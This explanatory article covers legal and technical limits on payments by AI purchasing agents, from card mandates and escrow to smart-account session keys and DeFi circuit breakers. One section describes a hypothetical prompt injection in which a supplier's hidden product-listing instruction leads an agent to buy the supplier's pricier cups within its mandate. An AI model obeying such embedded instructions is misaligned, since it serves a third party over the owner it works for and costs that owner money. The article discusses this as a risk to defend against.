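Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as irreversible. It had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts did not accept that this entitled it to cancel these trades.

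Quoine also argued that the customers had bought by mistake. Because software had made the trades, the court looked at the state of mind of B2C2's programmer. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* summarises the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The test covers the programmer's knowledge at any time from writing the program until the trade.

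The trial judge found that the programmer chose the default mainly to keep the software running when prices were missing, and the appeal court agreed that no mistake invalidated the trades. A price band in the exchange's software could have blocked the trades. If it had failed closed, stopping trades when outside prices stopped arriving, the fault would have become apparent before anyone lost money.

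The test is harder to apply to a language model. B2C2's software always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer could have worked out what it would offer. Nobody can do that reliably for an agent built on a language model, and it isn't obvious whether the "programmer" would be the company that trained the model or the shop owner who wrote the agent's instructions.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which most US states have adopted, lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system cancel the result if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must promptly report the mistake, follow reasonable instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it.

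This helps a customer who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, but not an owner whose own agent makes the mistake. That owner has to rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake, with one exception. If the two sides agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it, that side can escape an error in a message between them that the other would have caught by following the procedure. The shop could therefore agree with its suppliers that both will confirm any unusually large order.

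UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law explains that the law covers automated systems on either side, including those whose output nobody can predict. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not change this.

Article 8 prevents the other side from relying on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Countries that adopt the Model Law may leave this article out.

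Suppose a misplaced decimal point leads the shop's agent to agree to $2,250 for the cups instead of $225. A supplier who sells them for about $180 should realise something is wrong, so the owner might get out of the deal under article 8. The owner would have little chance of doing so at $225, because a buyer in a hurry might well pay that much. Even at $2,250, an owner who let the agent make binding offers with no price check could find it hard to argue that nobody could have expected such an error.

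The parties can also settle the question in their contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Meanwhile, the shop could add a term to its supply contracts allowing either side to cancel, within a day, any automated order priced above twice or below half the supplier's list price. Both sides should sign the term, because a notice on a website did not protect Quoine.

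## Building limits into payment cards and blockchain wallets

A right to cancel a bad deal is easier to use if the shop hasn't paid yet. The system that holds the shop's money can refuse a payment, and which system the shop uses affects whether anyone can get the money back.

A card issuer or bank enforces a spending limit by checking each payment against its own records, and its staff can raise the limit, freeze the account or reverse many mistaken charges. On a blockchain, the wallet's own code can enforce the limit. Many separate computers keep the record of who owns what, and a transfer usually stands once they have settled it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts a mistaken request to an ordinary web service with a mistaken blockchain transaction, which can cause a permanent loss.

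Developers still have reasons to use blockchains. A card issuer has to approve every payment separately, which the survey *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes as a poor fit for agents that make many tiny payments. Gong adds that conventional finance requires anyone who wants to transact to pass identity checks and open an account first, while a program can control a blockchain address without doing either.

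### Virtual cards

A *virtual card* is a card number that an issuer creates for a particular use and links to an existing account. The owner can give the agent this number and keep the main card private. A payment then works like this:

1. The agent gives the virtual card number to the supplier.
2. The supplier's payment processor sends the issuer the amount and the supplier's identity.
3. The issuer compares these with the card's rules and approves or declines the payment.
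4. If it approves, the issuer sets the money aside and pays the supplier later.

Suppose the owner has accepted the $225 deal for takeaway cups. The payment software could create a card that works for only one purchase, of up to $225, from the cup supplier until 6 p.m. If the supplier's website leaks the card number, a thief can't use it elsewhere. For paper bags, the owner could create a longer-lasting card that enforces the earlier limit of $300 a day at one supplier.

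The issuer usually doesn't see a list of the goods, so it can't tell whether the agent bought cups or bags from a supplier that sells both. The final charge can also exceed the amount the issuer approved, for example when a restaurant adds a tip. An expired card stops payments but doesn't cancel the debts, such as the remaining instalments on a 12-month contract.

*AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the payments processor FIS endorsed giving agents virtual cards with built-in spending limits and lists of approved merchants.

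### Signed purchase mandates

A virtual card's rules cover how much the agent may pay and to whom, but they don't record what the owner wanted. The owner can record that in a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy. Producing the signature requires the owner's secret key, and changing the statement afterwards invalidates the signature.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a scheme for such mandates. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the user is present, the merchant signs a list of goods and prices, and the user approves it in a *cart mandate*. If the user will be away, they sign an *intent mandate* in advance, with conditions that the agent's purchase has to meet. The bank or card network can learn from a separate *payment mandate* that an agent was involved.

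The shop's owner might sign an intent mandate for up to $200 of paper bags from either of two suppliers by Friday. At $60 an order, the fourth would exceed the limit, but the mandate stops it only if someone keeps a running total and checks each order against the mandate. If each supplier looks at its own order alone, all 75 orders in the loop could pass, and the mandate would serve only as evidence in a later dispute.

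Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* splits the evidence so that each company sees only what it needs. A first credential identifies the user's key, and the user then signs the limits on what the agent may do. When the agent buys something, it produces two more credentials, one with the payment details for the payment network and one with the contents of the order for the merchant. Each company can check the credential it receives against the user's limits.

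Another survey titled *SoK*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that AP2 was still at an early stage, with no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026. An owner therefore can't assume that a supplier will check a mandate, and should keep a limit at the card issuer as well.

### What a chargeback covers

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment after a dispute. The cardholder tells the issuer what went wrong, and the issuer can take the money back from the merchant's bank. The merchant may contest this with evidence such as a delivery receipt. Card networks often allow about 120 days to dispute a charge, so a chargeback can help even if nobody notices the problem for weeks.

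Disputing a card charge works best against a dishonest supplier or a thief. A shop whose agent orders bags has a good case if the bags never arrive, if the supplier charges twice, or if someone steals the card number. Its case is probably weaker if the agent made a bad decision. US credit card rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use, but they define this as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority, from which the cardholder gets no benefit. An owner who gave the agent a card to buy supplies has probably given it that authority.

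In the paper-bag loop, the supplier could produce 75 valid orders and 75 delivery receipts, so the owner would probably lose the dispute. The owner would do better to ask the supplier for a return.

A signed mandate could change the result. It would support the owner if it covered only paper bags and the agent bought a television, but it would support the merchant if it allowed the purchase. AP2 and Verifiable Intent provide this evidence, but neither sets rules for refunds, as Hua and colleagues point out.

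Bank transfers usually offer less protection than cards. A bank can ask for a mistaken transfer back, but it may need the recipient's agreement.

### What companies offer in late 2026

Retailers are starting to set limits too. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduces Agent Profiles, along with terms that agents must follow and a gateway through which they can order. Walmart announced these on October 21 and planned to launch the profiles within a month.

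An agent that shops at Walmart without a profile signs in as the customer, so its orders appear among the customer's own. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a profile gives each agent a separate order history and keeps the customer's card number from it. The customer can approve every purchase or set a spending limit, and can turn off the agent's permissions at any time.

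Walmart gives $50, $100 and $200 as examples of limits, but Rijo notes that the company doesn't specify whether a limit applies to each order, each day or each month. If an agent places 12 orders a day, a $100 limit could allow up to $1,200 a day or only $100 a month, so a customer should find out which applies before relying on the limit.

The limit also covers only purchases from Walmart. Amazon keeps outside agents off its site altogether. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September. Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab also block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money. A bank may therefore refuse an agent's payments even if the owner has given the agent the bank password.

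Mastercard's Agent Pay works at the level of the card network, letting agents pay with substitute card credentials within limits on what the user has delegated. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) describes the June launch of a product for payments between agents, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Deploys New Risk Insights to Support Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the company added trust and intelligence services to Agent Pay in September. Mastercard demonstrated its product for payments between agents in October in *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). Roberts's *AI agents are shopping like never before* (2026) reports that Mastercard's head of product that month called the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Muse a "turning point".

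### Within the limit and still unauthorised

A purchase can satisfy every limit and still not be what the principal authorised. Suppose the shop's mandate allows up to $200 for takeaway cups from five approved suppliers, and the agent finds suitable cups for $180. Another approved supplier has hidden an instruction in its product listing for agents to buy its $198 cups because health rules require them. The agent follows the instruction and buys the $198 cups.

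The card issuer has no reason to refuse the payment, because the amount, payee and date are all within the mandate and the agent signs with its real key. But the supplier in effect chose the cups, although the owner had asked the agent to choose them.

*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites research on this weakness in AP2 by Louck, Dvir and Stulman, who show that an agent can manipulate the contents of a cart within the limits a user approved. They propose tying the agent's decision to the transaction.

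The owner can reduce the damage by setting the limit close to the normal price. With a $200 limit on $180 cups, the trick costs the shop at most $20 per order, but a $500 limit would allow a loss of $320. For an expensive or unusual purchase, the owner should approve the actual cart instead of signing a general mandate in advance.

### Escrow and underwriting

If no limit blocks a bad transaction, someone has to bear the loss. The *Agentic Risk Standard*, which Hua and colleagues proposed in April 2026, would settle who bears it before the work starts. It covers jobs in which a principal hires an agent run by another business.

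Some jobs put only the agent's fee at risk. Suppose the shop hires an agent to design a menu for $50 and pays the money into *escrow*, where a third party or a program holds it. An evaluator compares the menu with the signed agreement. The money goes to the business that runs the agent if the menu meets the agreement, and back to the shop if it doesn't.

Escrow isn't enough if the agent needs the user's money to do the job. In an example from the paper, a user named Andy wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars and agrees to pay a $2 fee. The fee goes into escrow, but the agent needs the $10 before anyone can check the result. An *underwriter*, which works like an insurer, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20. It also requires the business that runs the agent to deposit $1 as collateral.

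Andy's assistant can arrange the job, but it can't release the $10 unless Andy or the underwriter also approves. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the business can lose its deposit, and the underwriter pays the rest of the claim up to the policy's limit.

| What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The work fails and the fee is still in escrow | The business goes unpaid, and the principal gets the fee back |
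| A covered failure loses the principal's money | The business, up to its deposit, then the underwriter |
| The loss exceeds the policy's limit | The principal, for the excess |
| The principal goes ahead without cover | The principal |
| The job succeeds, but the principal's own agent shouldn't have ordered it | The principal |

The last row would apply to the paper-bag loop. The supplier delivers what the shop's agent ordered, so each job counts as a success. The standard therefore protects the shop much better from an agent it hires than from the agent that orders on its behalf.

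In the paper's simulation, the underwriter sets the premium with a simple formula:

premium = *p* × (*M* − *D*) × (1 + *λ*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability of a covered failure, *M* is the money at risk, *D* is the deposit, and *λ* is a markup for costs and profit. Suppose the shop hands over $1,000, the deposit is $500, the probability of failure is 10 percent and the markup is 20 percent. The underwriter collects a premium of 0.1 × $500 × 1.2, or $60. If the job fails, the business loses $500 and the underwriter pays out $500.

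Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. With accurate risk estimates and no markup, users chose cover for 44.6 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended $1,412 short. A 10 percent markup left the underwriter with $3,419. With a 100 percent markup, users chose cover for 12.6 percent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 percent.

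Cover can be cheap and popular because the underwriter has misjudged the risk. When the underwriter treated every job as safe, users chose cover for 82 percent of jobs and the underwriter lost $67,483. A real underwriter with such losses might be unable to pay claims, leaving users to bear the losses despite their cover.

These results come from assumed failure rates and assumed rules for how people behave. The loss figures also leave out the premiums users paid, so they overstate how much better off users were. Setting fair premiums under the standard requires reliable failure rates, and few agents have a long enough record to provide them.

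ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is another proposal for escrow. It gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. According to Mao and colleagues, its designers cited more than $3 million in payments between agents without escrow or verification, though nobody has audited that figure. In discussing a similar system, Mao and colleagues also warn that an attacker may target the evaluator, since anyone who can get a bad job approved can release the money.

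### Why a private key gives an agent everything

An ordinary blockchain account has a *private key*, a secret number used to produce signatures the network accepts. The network checks that the signature is valid, but not who used the key or what the owner wanted. Algithami compares the key to a bearer asset such as cash, which in practice belongs to whoever holds it.

If the shop's owner gives the agent the key to an account holding $20,000, the agent can send the whole balance to anyone. A cap in the agent's payment tool doesn't limit someone who copies the key and uses it with other software. The owner also can't cancel the key the way an issuer cancels a card, so the only way to protect the money is to move it to a new account before the thief takes it.

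The owner could keep a small balance in the agent's account, or put the key in separate software that signs only permitted payments, but anyone who breaks into that software gets full control. A smart account, a wallet that is itself a smart contract, can instead hold the money and check the rules, so the agent never needs the owner's key.

### A payment from a smart account

ERC-4337 is a widely used standard for smart accounts on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Suppose the shop's agent tries to pay a supplier $60 in USDC, a *stablecoin* (a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar).

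1. **Request.** The agent writes a *user operation*, which identifies the shop's account, the payment and the highest network fee the account will pay. The agent signs it with a session key, a limited signing key that the owner can revoke, and sends it to a relay service called a *bundler*.
2. **Validation.** The bundler submits it to the *entry point*, a contract that handles operations for many accounts. The entry point calls the shop's account, which checks the signature and a sequence number. The number prevents anyone from using the same operation twice.
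3. **Rule check.** The account looks up the session key's rules. It checks whether the supplier is on the approved list, whether $60 is within the limit for one payment, and whether the day's total would go over the cap. If any check fails, it rejects the operation.
4. **Execution.** The entry point tells the account to make the payment, and the USDC contract moves 60 USDC to the supplier.

The AI model is not involved after the first step, so even if a malicious web page caused the agent to request $5,000, the account's code would still reject it.

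A carelessly designed wallet can reintroduce the race between two agents, because the entry point validates all the operations in a batch before it executes any of them. If the account reads the day's total during validation but adds each payment to it only during execution, two payments could both pass against the same remaining budget. The account should update the total during validation or check it again before it pays.

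A failed payment can cost money too. If execution fails after validation, the shop's account still pays the network fee unless someone else has agreed to cover it. An agent that keeps retrying could spend the account's entire balance on fees, so fees need a cap too.

### Allowances, session keys and delegations

An owner can give an agent limited access to funds on a blockchain through a token allowance, a session key or a delegation. A *token allowance* is a standing permission to move tokens from the owner's account. A *session key* works through a smart account, as in the example above. A *delegation* under the draft standard ERC-7710 is a signed permission that lets someone else use a smart account within conditions called *caveats*.

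| | Token allowance | Session key | ERC-7710 delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks the rules | The token's contract | The smart account | A delegation manager and a contract for each caveat |
| Rules it can express | One spender and a maximum total | Any that the account supports, such as payees, daily totals and an expiry date | Any with a caveat, such as tokens, payees, amounts per period, times and number of uses |
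| Main weakness | The spender can pay anyone, and the standard version never expires | Wallets support different rules | Anything the caveats don't restrict is allowed |
| How the owner revokes it | Sets the allowance to zero | Removes the key from the account | Disables the delegation in the manager |

An allowance suits a contract that the owner trusts to collect a known amount. It is a poor way to limit an agent, because the agent can choose the recipient. Some newer systems add an expiry date to allowances, but the spender can still send the money anywhere before that date.

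A session key can enforce rules that depend on past payments, such as a daily total, and can prevent the agent from changing those rules. The owner has to confirm that the particular wallet supports each of these protections, because a wallet can offer session keys without supporting any of them.

Delegations are more flexible, but the owner has to restrict everything that matters. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You et al.) explains how a caveat naming the payee can fail. If the agent may call only the transfer function, the money can go only to that payee. But if the agent may also create allowances, it can give the payee one, and the payee can then send the money to anyone.

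Revoking an agent's permission to spend from a blockchain wallet takes a transaction, and an attacker may spend the money before that transaction settles. Any such permission should therefore also have an expiry date.

### The shop's limits as a session key

The owner puts $5,000 in a smart account for purchasing and gives the agent a session key with these rules:

| Rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Token | USDC only |
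| Permitted action | Transfers only, with no new allowances |
| Payees | The blockchain addresses of five approved suppliers |
| Each payment | Up to $200 |
| Each supplier | Up to $300 a day |
| All payments | Up to $1,000 a day and $5,000 in total |
| Network fees | Up to $5 a day |
| Expiry | Seven days after the owner creates the key |
| Changes to the rules | Only with the owner's own key |

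In the paper-bag loop, the account would allow five $60 orders and refuse the sixth. If the daily totals reset at midnight, another five would go through before the owner checked at 8 a.m., for a total of $600. If the wallet supports it, the owner could avoid the reset with a token bucket, which limits spending over any period.

A thief who stole the session key could pay only the five suppliers. Over the week, the shop could lose at most $5,000 plus $35 in network fees through the key. An email login would still let the agent sign contracts that the key doesn't cover.

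The owner has to enter the amounts correctly, which can be tricky because tokens use different units. USDC divides each dollar into a million units, so a $200 limit is entered as 200,000,000. Many other tokens divide each coin into a billion billion units. Software that used that number for USDC would turn a $200 limit into $200 trillion. You et al. include mistakes of this kind in their tests.

Before handing over the key, the owner should use it to try a $201 payment to an approved supplier and a $1 payment to an address that isn't on the list, and confirm that both fail.

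### What wallets fail to check

An owner can sign away more than they intended even when the wallet shows the right payee, amount and date. You et al. give the example of a buyer who agrees to pay a coffee company up to $25 in USDC by Friday. The wallet receives a *permit*, a signed message that creates an allowance for the company. The name, amount and Friday deadline on the screen match what the buyer approved.

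But the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. Once someone has submitted it, the allowance doesn't expire, and whoever controls the company's key can send the $25 to any address. A thief who breaks into the company months later could still take the money.

To see which checks catch such problems, You and colleagues generated 2,130 signed objects of the types that agent payments use. They ran nearly 63,000 sequences of actions against them, using mostly the same contract code as real systems. In 1,680 cases, someone could move money outside the buyer's limits.

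Of these dangerous objects, 265 passed two checks: one of the displayed details and expiry date, and one against a list of approved addresses. Some created allowances like the one for coffee. Others became valid too early or let small payments add up to more than the cap. In 30 cases, a retry had produced two valid authorisations for one purchase, so a dishonest party could collect payment twice.

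Some wallets simulate a payment before the owner signs. In the tests, simulating the intended payment missed half of the 1,680 dangerous objects. A simulation shows what happens if everyone uses the signature as planned, but an attacker can use it later, reuse it or choose another recipient.

You et al. built a checker called Closure that works out every payment a signature could permit and compares each with the buyer's limits. It rejected all 1,680 dangerous payment objects and accepted all 450 safe ones. The team wrote both the checker and most of the attacks, but a separate testing tool that generated its own attacks also found no way past it. The objects were artificial, so the results don't show how often real agents or merchants produce dangerous ones.

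A signature should fix who gets paid, cap the total and set a time after which no payment can happen. A daily limit has to be multiplied by the number of days it lasts, so permission to pay one supplier up to $300 a day for a week allows $2,100 in total. You et al. want wallets to state directly what a signature allows. For the coffee permit, the screen would read "anyone holding this can send up to 25 USDC to any address, forever".

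### Time locks and reversible tokens

Once a payment that meets all the rules settles on a blockchain, there is no card issuer to reverse it through a chargeback. A *time lock* gives the owner a chance to stop the payment before it settles. The agent's key can request a withdrawal, but the contract waits for a set period before releasing the money. During that time, a separate *cancel key* can stop the withdrawal.

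Someone who steals the cancel key can block the shop's payments but can't spend its money, so the owner can safely give copies to a trusted employee and a monitoring service. The agent shouldn't have a copy, since an attacker who controlled the agent could then block legitimate payments. Malte Möser, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer proposed a similar arrangement for bitcoin in 2016, with a recovery key that could reverse a withdrawal during the waiting period.

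The delay must also apply to rule changes. Otherwise, a thief with enough access could shorten the wait to one second and then withdraw everything. As with any hold, the delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the problem and cancel.

Waiting makes the shop a less attractive customer. A supplier who knows that the shop can cancel for 24 hours will probably not ship before then, and the cup supplier's offer would expire at 6 p.m. with the payment still pending. The owner could avoid most of these delays by keeping $5,000 in the account with the session key and the other $15,000 behind a time lock. Ordinary orders would go through immediately, and the owner would request a top-up once a week, a day before it was needed. A thief who got into the purchasing account couldn't reach the time-locked money.

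A time lock doesn't help if the supplier takes the payment and never delivers. *Reversible tokens* are meant to allow recovery after the money has moved. In 2022 Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University proposed ERC-20R and ERC-721R, reversible versions of two common kinds of Ethereum token. For a limited time after a transfer, a victim could ask a panel of judges to freeze the disputed tokens. The judges would then hear evidence and decide whether to return the tokens.

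This is closer to a chargeback, but it needs judges whom both sides trust. A thief may pass the tokens on within seconds, so the system has to trace them through later accounts and may freeze money that an innocent person has accepted. Some stablecoin issuers can already freeze stolen tokens, but this only helps if they choose to do it and act in time.

The main drawback is that a payment isn't final until the dispute period ends. If that period lasts three days, a supplier who receives $60 for paper bags can't be sure of keeping the money until the three days are up, and neither can anyone the supplier pays with it. Exchanges would have to wait before swapping reversible tokens for ordinary ones, or risk taking the loss if the payment is reversed. The supplier might charge more for accepting reversible tokens, or insist on ordinary USDC.

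## Pausing smart contracts and limiting outflows

A smart account's rules protect only the money inside it. Suppose the shop's agent moves $10,000 of spare USDC into a lending contract, which pools many customers' deposits and lends them out for interest. The money's safety then depends on that contract's code. A thief who finds a bug in the code can take the money without touching the shop's wallet or breaking any rule on the session key.

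The theft can also be very fast. A blockchain transaction can contain many steps that all take effect together, so one transaction may be enough to empty a contract. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers who held five of the nine keys to the Ronin bridge took $624 million in one batch in March 2022.

Decentralised finance, or *DeFi*, consists of financial services built from smart contracts, and a *protocol* is a set of contracts that provides one service. When calculating the worst loss, the owner counts the whole $10,000 under open positions unless the protocol has its own limits.

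### The manual pause

Many protocols have a pause function. Someone with the right key sends a transaction, and the contract blocks withdrawals, new loans or whatever else its programmers made pausable. Often several people have to sign the transaction, so that no one person can stop the service.

For years, most teams were too slow to pause their contracts when attacked. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2022) studied incidents up to April 2022 and found that 87 of 183 victims were able to pause. Of those, 51 paused within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

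In 56 percent of the attacks, the attackers used more than one transaction, which left time for a faster response. They typically published their attack contract first and used it later, so software that examined new contracts could in principle have raised an alarm before any money moved.

Teams now use bots that watch for unusual activity and pause the protocol automatically. Dotcom's *Defensive Protocol Design* recommends giving such a bot a key that can only pause the protocol, because an automated key is easier to steal than one kept offline. The bot's criteria can stay private, whereas an attacker can read a threshold written into a contract and split the attack into pieces that stay below it.

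Bots can fail when the network is busy, which is often when trouble starts. On March 12, 2020, bidding bots stalled in auctions run by the lending protocol Maker because network fees had soared. Other bidders then took collateral without paying the usual price. A bot that pauses contracts must be able to raise its fee and try again.

### Limiting outflows with ERC-7265

An outflow limit works without anyone noticing the theft. In July 2023 a group of developers proposed ERC-7265, a standard circuit breaker that a protocol's contracts could call. QuillAudits' *Defusing DeFi Hacks* describes its functions, which work roughly like this:

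1. **Set the limit.** An administrator registers each token and the share of it that may leave in a given time.
2. **Record.** Whenever tokens enter or leave the protocol, its contracts report the amount to the breaker, which keeps a running total.
3. **Compare.** The breaker checks the total against the limit.
4. **Delay or reject.** If a withdrawal crosses the limit, the breaker either holds the tokens for later collection or makes the withdrawal fail. The developers choose which.
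5. **Resume.** Withdrawals restart after a cooldown period or when the administrator overrides the limit. After a real theft, the administrator can shut the system down and move the remaining funds.

Suppose the lending protocol holds $100 million and lets 10 percent leave every four hours. A thief who could otherwise have taken everything gets about $10 million before the breaker trips. But if the four-hour windows are fixed and one ends at 4 p.m., the thief can take $10 million at 3:59 and another $10 million at 4:01. (The second sum falls to $9 million if the software recalculates the limit from the new balance.)

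A daily cap that resets at midnight has the same problem, and a token bucket solves it here too. Chainlink's *CCIP v1.6.0 RateLimiter Library API Reference* documents a token bucket for transfers between blockchains. A thief who emptied a bucket that holds $10 million and refills at $2.5 million an hour could take only about $83,000 more in those two minutes.

If the protocol shares a $10 million loss evenly, the shop loses $1,000 of its $10,000. It could lose more if other customers withdraw in full first, because the customers who remain would bear the whole loss.

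The limit mainly gives operators time to respond. The same bucket would still let $70 million out over 24 hours. Perpl's *Withdrawal Rate Limiter* likewise describes an hourly cap as giving operators about 60 minutes to detect a theft and freeze the attacker.

### What the limit should count

Small choices in the design can make an outflow limit much weaker than it looks.

QuillAudits favours setting the outflow limit as a percentage of the protocol's holdings, so nobody has to remember to raise it as the protocol grows. Klas (2026), in *Circuit Breakers Can Break What They Protect*, prefers a fixed amount that the team reviews from time to time. An attacker who can inflate the measured holdings would also raise a percentage limit, just when it was needed. Basing the percentage on the previous week's average holdings would largely avoid both problems.

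A limit counted in tokens needs adjusting when the token's price changes. A limit of 10,000 ether allows outflows of $20 million when ether costs $2,000 and $40 million when it costs $4,000.

Klas also advises counting total withdrawals separately from withdrawals minus deposits. A system that tracks only the net figure lets a thief withdraw more when other people make deposits. If customers deposit $15 million during the four hours, $25 million can leave before the net outflow reaches $10 million.

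The breaker covers only the flows that developers connect to it. If one function pays out tokens without reporting them, a thief can use it to steal tokens without triggering the breaker. The breaker's code may also have bugs. *Circuit Breaker's unsafe casting results in errors during liquidity tracking*, a finding by the audit firm Zellic, describes one in which an extremely large withdrawal could turn into a negative number and be counted as a deposit. Zellic rated the bug low severity and unlikely to arise.

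### Trapping other people's money

A more serious objection is that someone can trip the breaker on purpose. Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* (2025), part of its audit of the Yeet protocol, warns that anyone with enough capital could hold other customers' funds hostage this way.

In the example, an attacker would need to deposit a little over $11.1 million, bringing the protocol's holdings to $111.1 million. Once the deposit no longer counts as a recent inflow, withdrawing it uses up the whole 10 percent. The attacker has broken no rule and may get all the money back, while the shop has to wait. A borrower might do this to delay the forced sale of their collateral, or a trader to profit from the panic.

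Zellic adds that when an administrator lifts the limit, the attacker can collect delayed funds at the same time as everyone else. It also found no way to recover stolen tokens that the breaker had held. The original proposal does list recovery functions, so this fault may be limited to the version Zellic reviewed.

*(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, an essay by a co-founder of the audit team Consensys Diligence, makes the same objection. Auditors there had spent years treating anything that could stop a contract from running as a vulnerability, and a breaker adds one deliberately. The essay considers letting recent deposits leave freely for a while, but an attacker can wait out a short period, and a longer one leaves new deposits unprotected for longer. It suggests offering two versions of a protocol, one with a breaker and one without, and letting customers choose.

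The proposal's supporters reply that developers can tune the settings. In Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts*, two of the proposal's developers say that protocols rarely lose 25 percent of their holdings suddenly except during a hack. Tuning helps prevent false alarms caused by ordinary customers, but an attacker can still set one off deliberately. A higher threshold makes that more expensive but also lets a thief take more before the breaker trips.

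A better answer, from Klas, is to make a tripped breaker less harmful. Customers can always close a position in full, which ends their market risk at once. They receive cash up to the limit immediately and a claim on the rest, which pays out when capacity returns. If the withdrawals turn out to be a theft, the team can cancel the thief's claims. A false alarm therefore only delays payouts to honest customers. In Upside's *Circuit Breaker, Pausing, and Liquidity Stress*, withdrawals also resume gradually as the allowance refills, but those above the limit fail in the meantime.

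A delay can still be expensive. If the shop needs its $10,000 to pay a supplier by 6 p.m., a four-hour wait could lose the deal. The agent's software also has to recognise a claim as a delayed withdrawal, or it may treat the withdrawal as failed and keep retrying, paying a network fee each time.

Some actions need an exemption or a much higher limit. When a borrower's collateral is no longer worth enough, other traders repay the loan and take the collateral, which protects the lenders. If the circuit breaker blocks these traders while prices are falling, the protocol is left with debts that nobody will repay. Klas, who builds circuit breakers and so has a stake in their success, warns of this risk in his own product. He also concedes that small protocols can't avoid false alarms, since one busy day may exceed any sensible limit.

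### Who may stop what

An outflow limit takes effect automatically, but someone has to trigger most emergency powers. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) classify these powers by *scope* (how much they stop) and *authority* (who can trigger them).

| Scope | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A whole blockchain | Validators, who run the network, halted BNB Chain during a $570 million bridge theft in 2022 |
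| Asset | One token | A board stopped major tokens from leaving through Gnosis's bridge in 2025 |
| Protocol | One service | Radiant Capital's council paused it on three blockchains in 2024 |
| Module | One function or market | Guardians of the lending protocol Aave can pause a single market |
| Account | Particular addresses | Flow restricted 1,060 addresses after a counterfeiting attack in 2025 |

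The authority to pause a contract can be held by a fixed set of key-holders, a council with a limited mandate, or all eligible voters. Key-holders can act far faster than voters, but they have more opportunity to abuse the power.

Elem and Talmon turn this trade-off into a formula for the expected cost of an emergency design *m*:

expected cost(*m*) = *K*(*m*) + Σ Pr[*h*] × (*t*(*m*) × *d*(*h*) + *b*(*m*))

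Here *K* is the cost of centralisation, which the protocol incurs even if nothing goes wrong, because customers trust it less. The sum runs over each type of attack *h*, with its probability Pr[*h*] and the rate *d* at which it causes losses. The design takes time *t* to stop the attack, and the stop itself causes disruption costing *b*.

Suppose the lending protocol has a 10 percent chance of an attack each year, and an attack would take $200,000 a minute. A key-holder can stop the attack in 30 minutes, and a council can stop it in 75. Either way, the pause does $1 million of harm to other customers.

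| | Key-holder | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen before the pause | $6 million | $15 million |
| Disruption | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected cost per year, before *K* | $700,000 | $1,600,000 |

The key-holder is the better choice unless giving one person this power costs the protocol at least $900,000 a year more than giving it to the council.

The formula can mislead for very fast attacks because it doesn't cap losses at the amount the protocol holds. At $5 million a minute, an attacker would drain the protocol's $100 million in 20 minutes, before either the key-holder or the council could act. The formula gives losses of $150 million for the key-holder and $375 million for the council, but the actual loss would be $100 million in both cases, so the key-holder's faster response wouldn't reduce it.

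With an outflow limit like the bucket described above, the thief could take at most $11.25 million before the key-holder acted and about $13.1 million before the council did. The council's slowness would then cost less than $190,000 a year on average. A good outflow limit therefore lets a protocol give the power to pause to a slower group that is harder to corrupt.

*K* is the hardest term to estimate. Elem and Talmon base it on a protocol's market value and the sentiment of online posts, which software scored from −1 to +1. The 271 posts averaged +0.028, which is nearly neutral. They take this as support for their view that friendlier communities lower the cost of emergency powers, but the posts don't show how those powers affect a protocol's value. They acknowledge that *K* and *b* are better treated as aids to thinking than as measurable quantities.

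Treating disruption as a one-time harm is also questionable. Elem and Talmon argue that a three-hour pause isn't three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. That may be true on average, but a customer with a payment due in two hours would strongly prefer the shorter pause.

### What 705 incidents show

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. An emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them, and someone used one in 130 of those. The 130 cases account for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion lost in the 601. People are more likely to step in when a theft is huge, so these figures don't show that intervention makes losses worse.

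For 52 cases with good records, they compared how long each kind of authority took.

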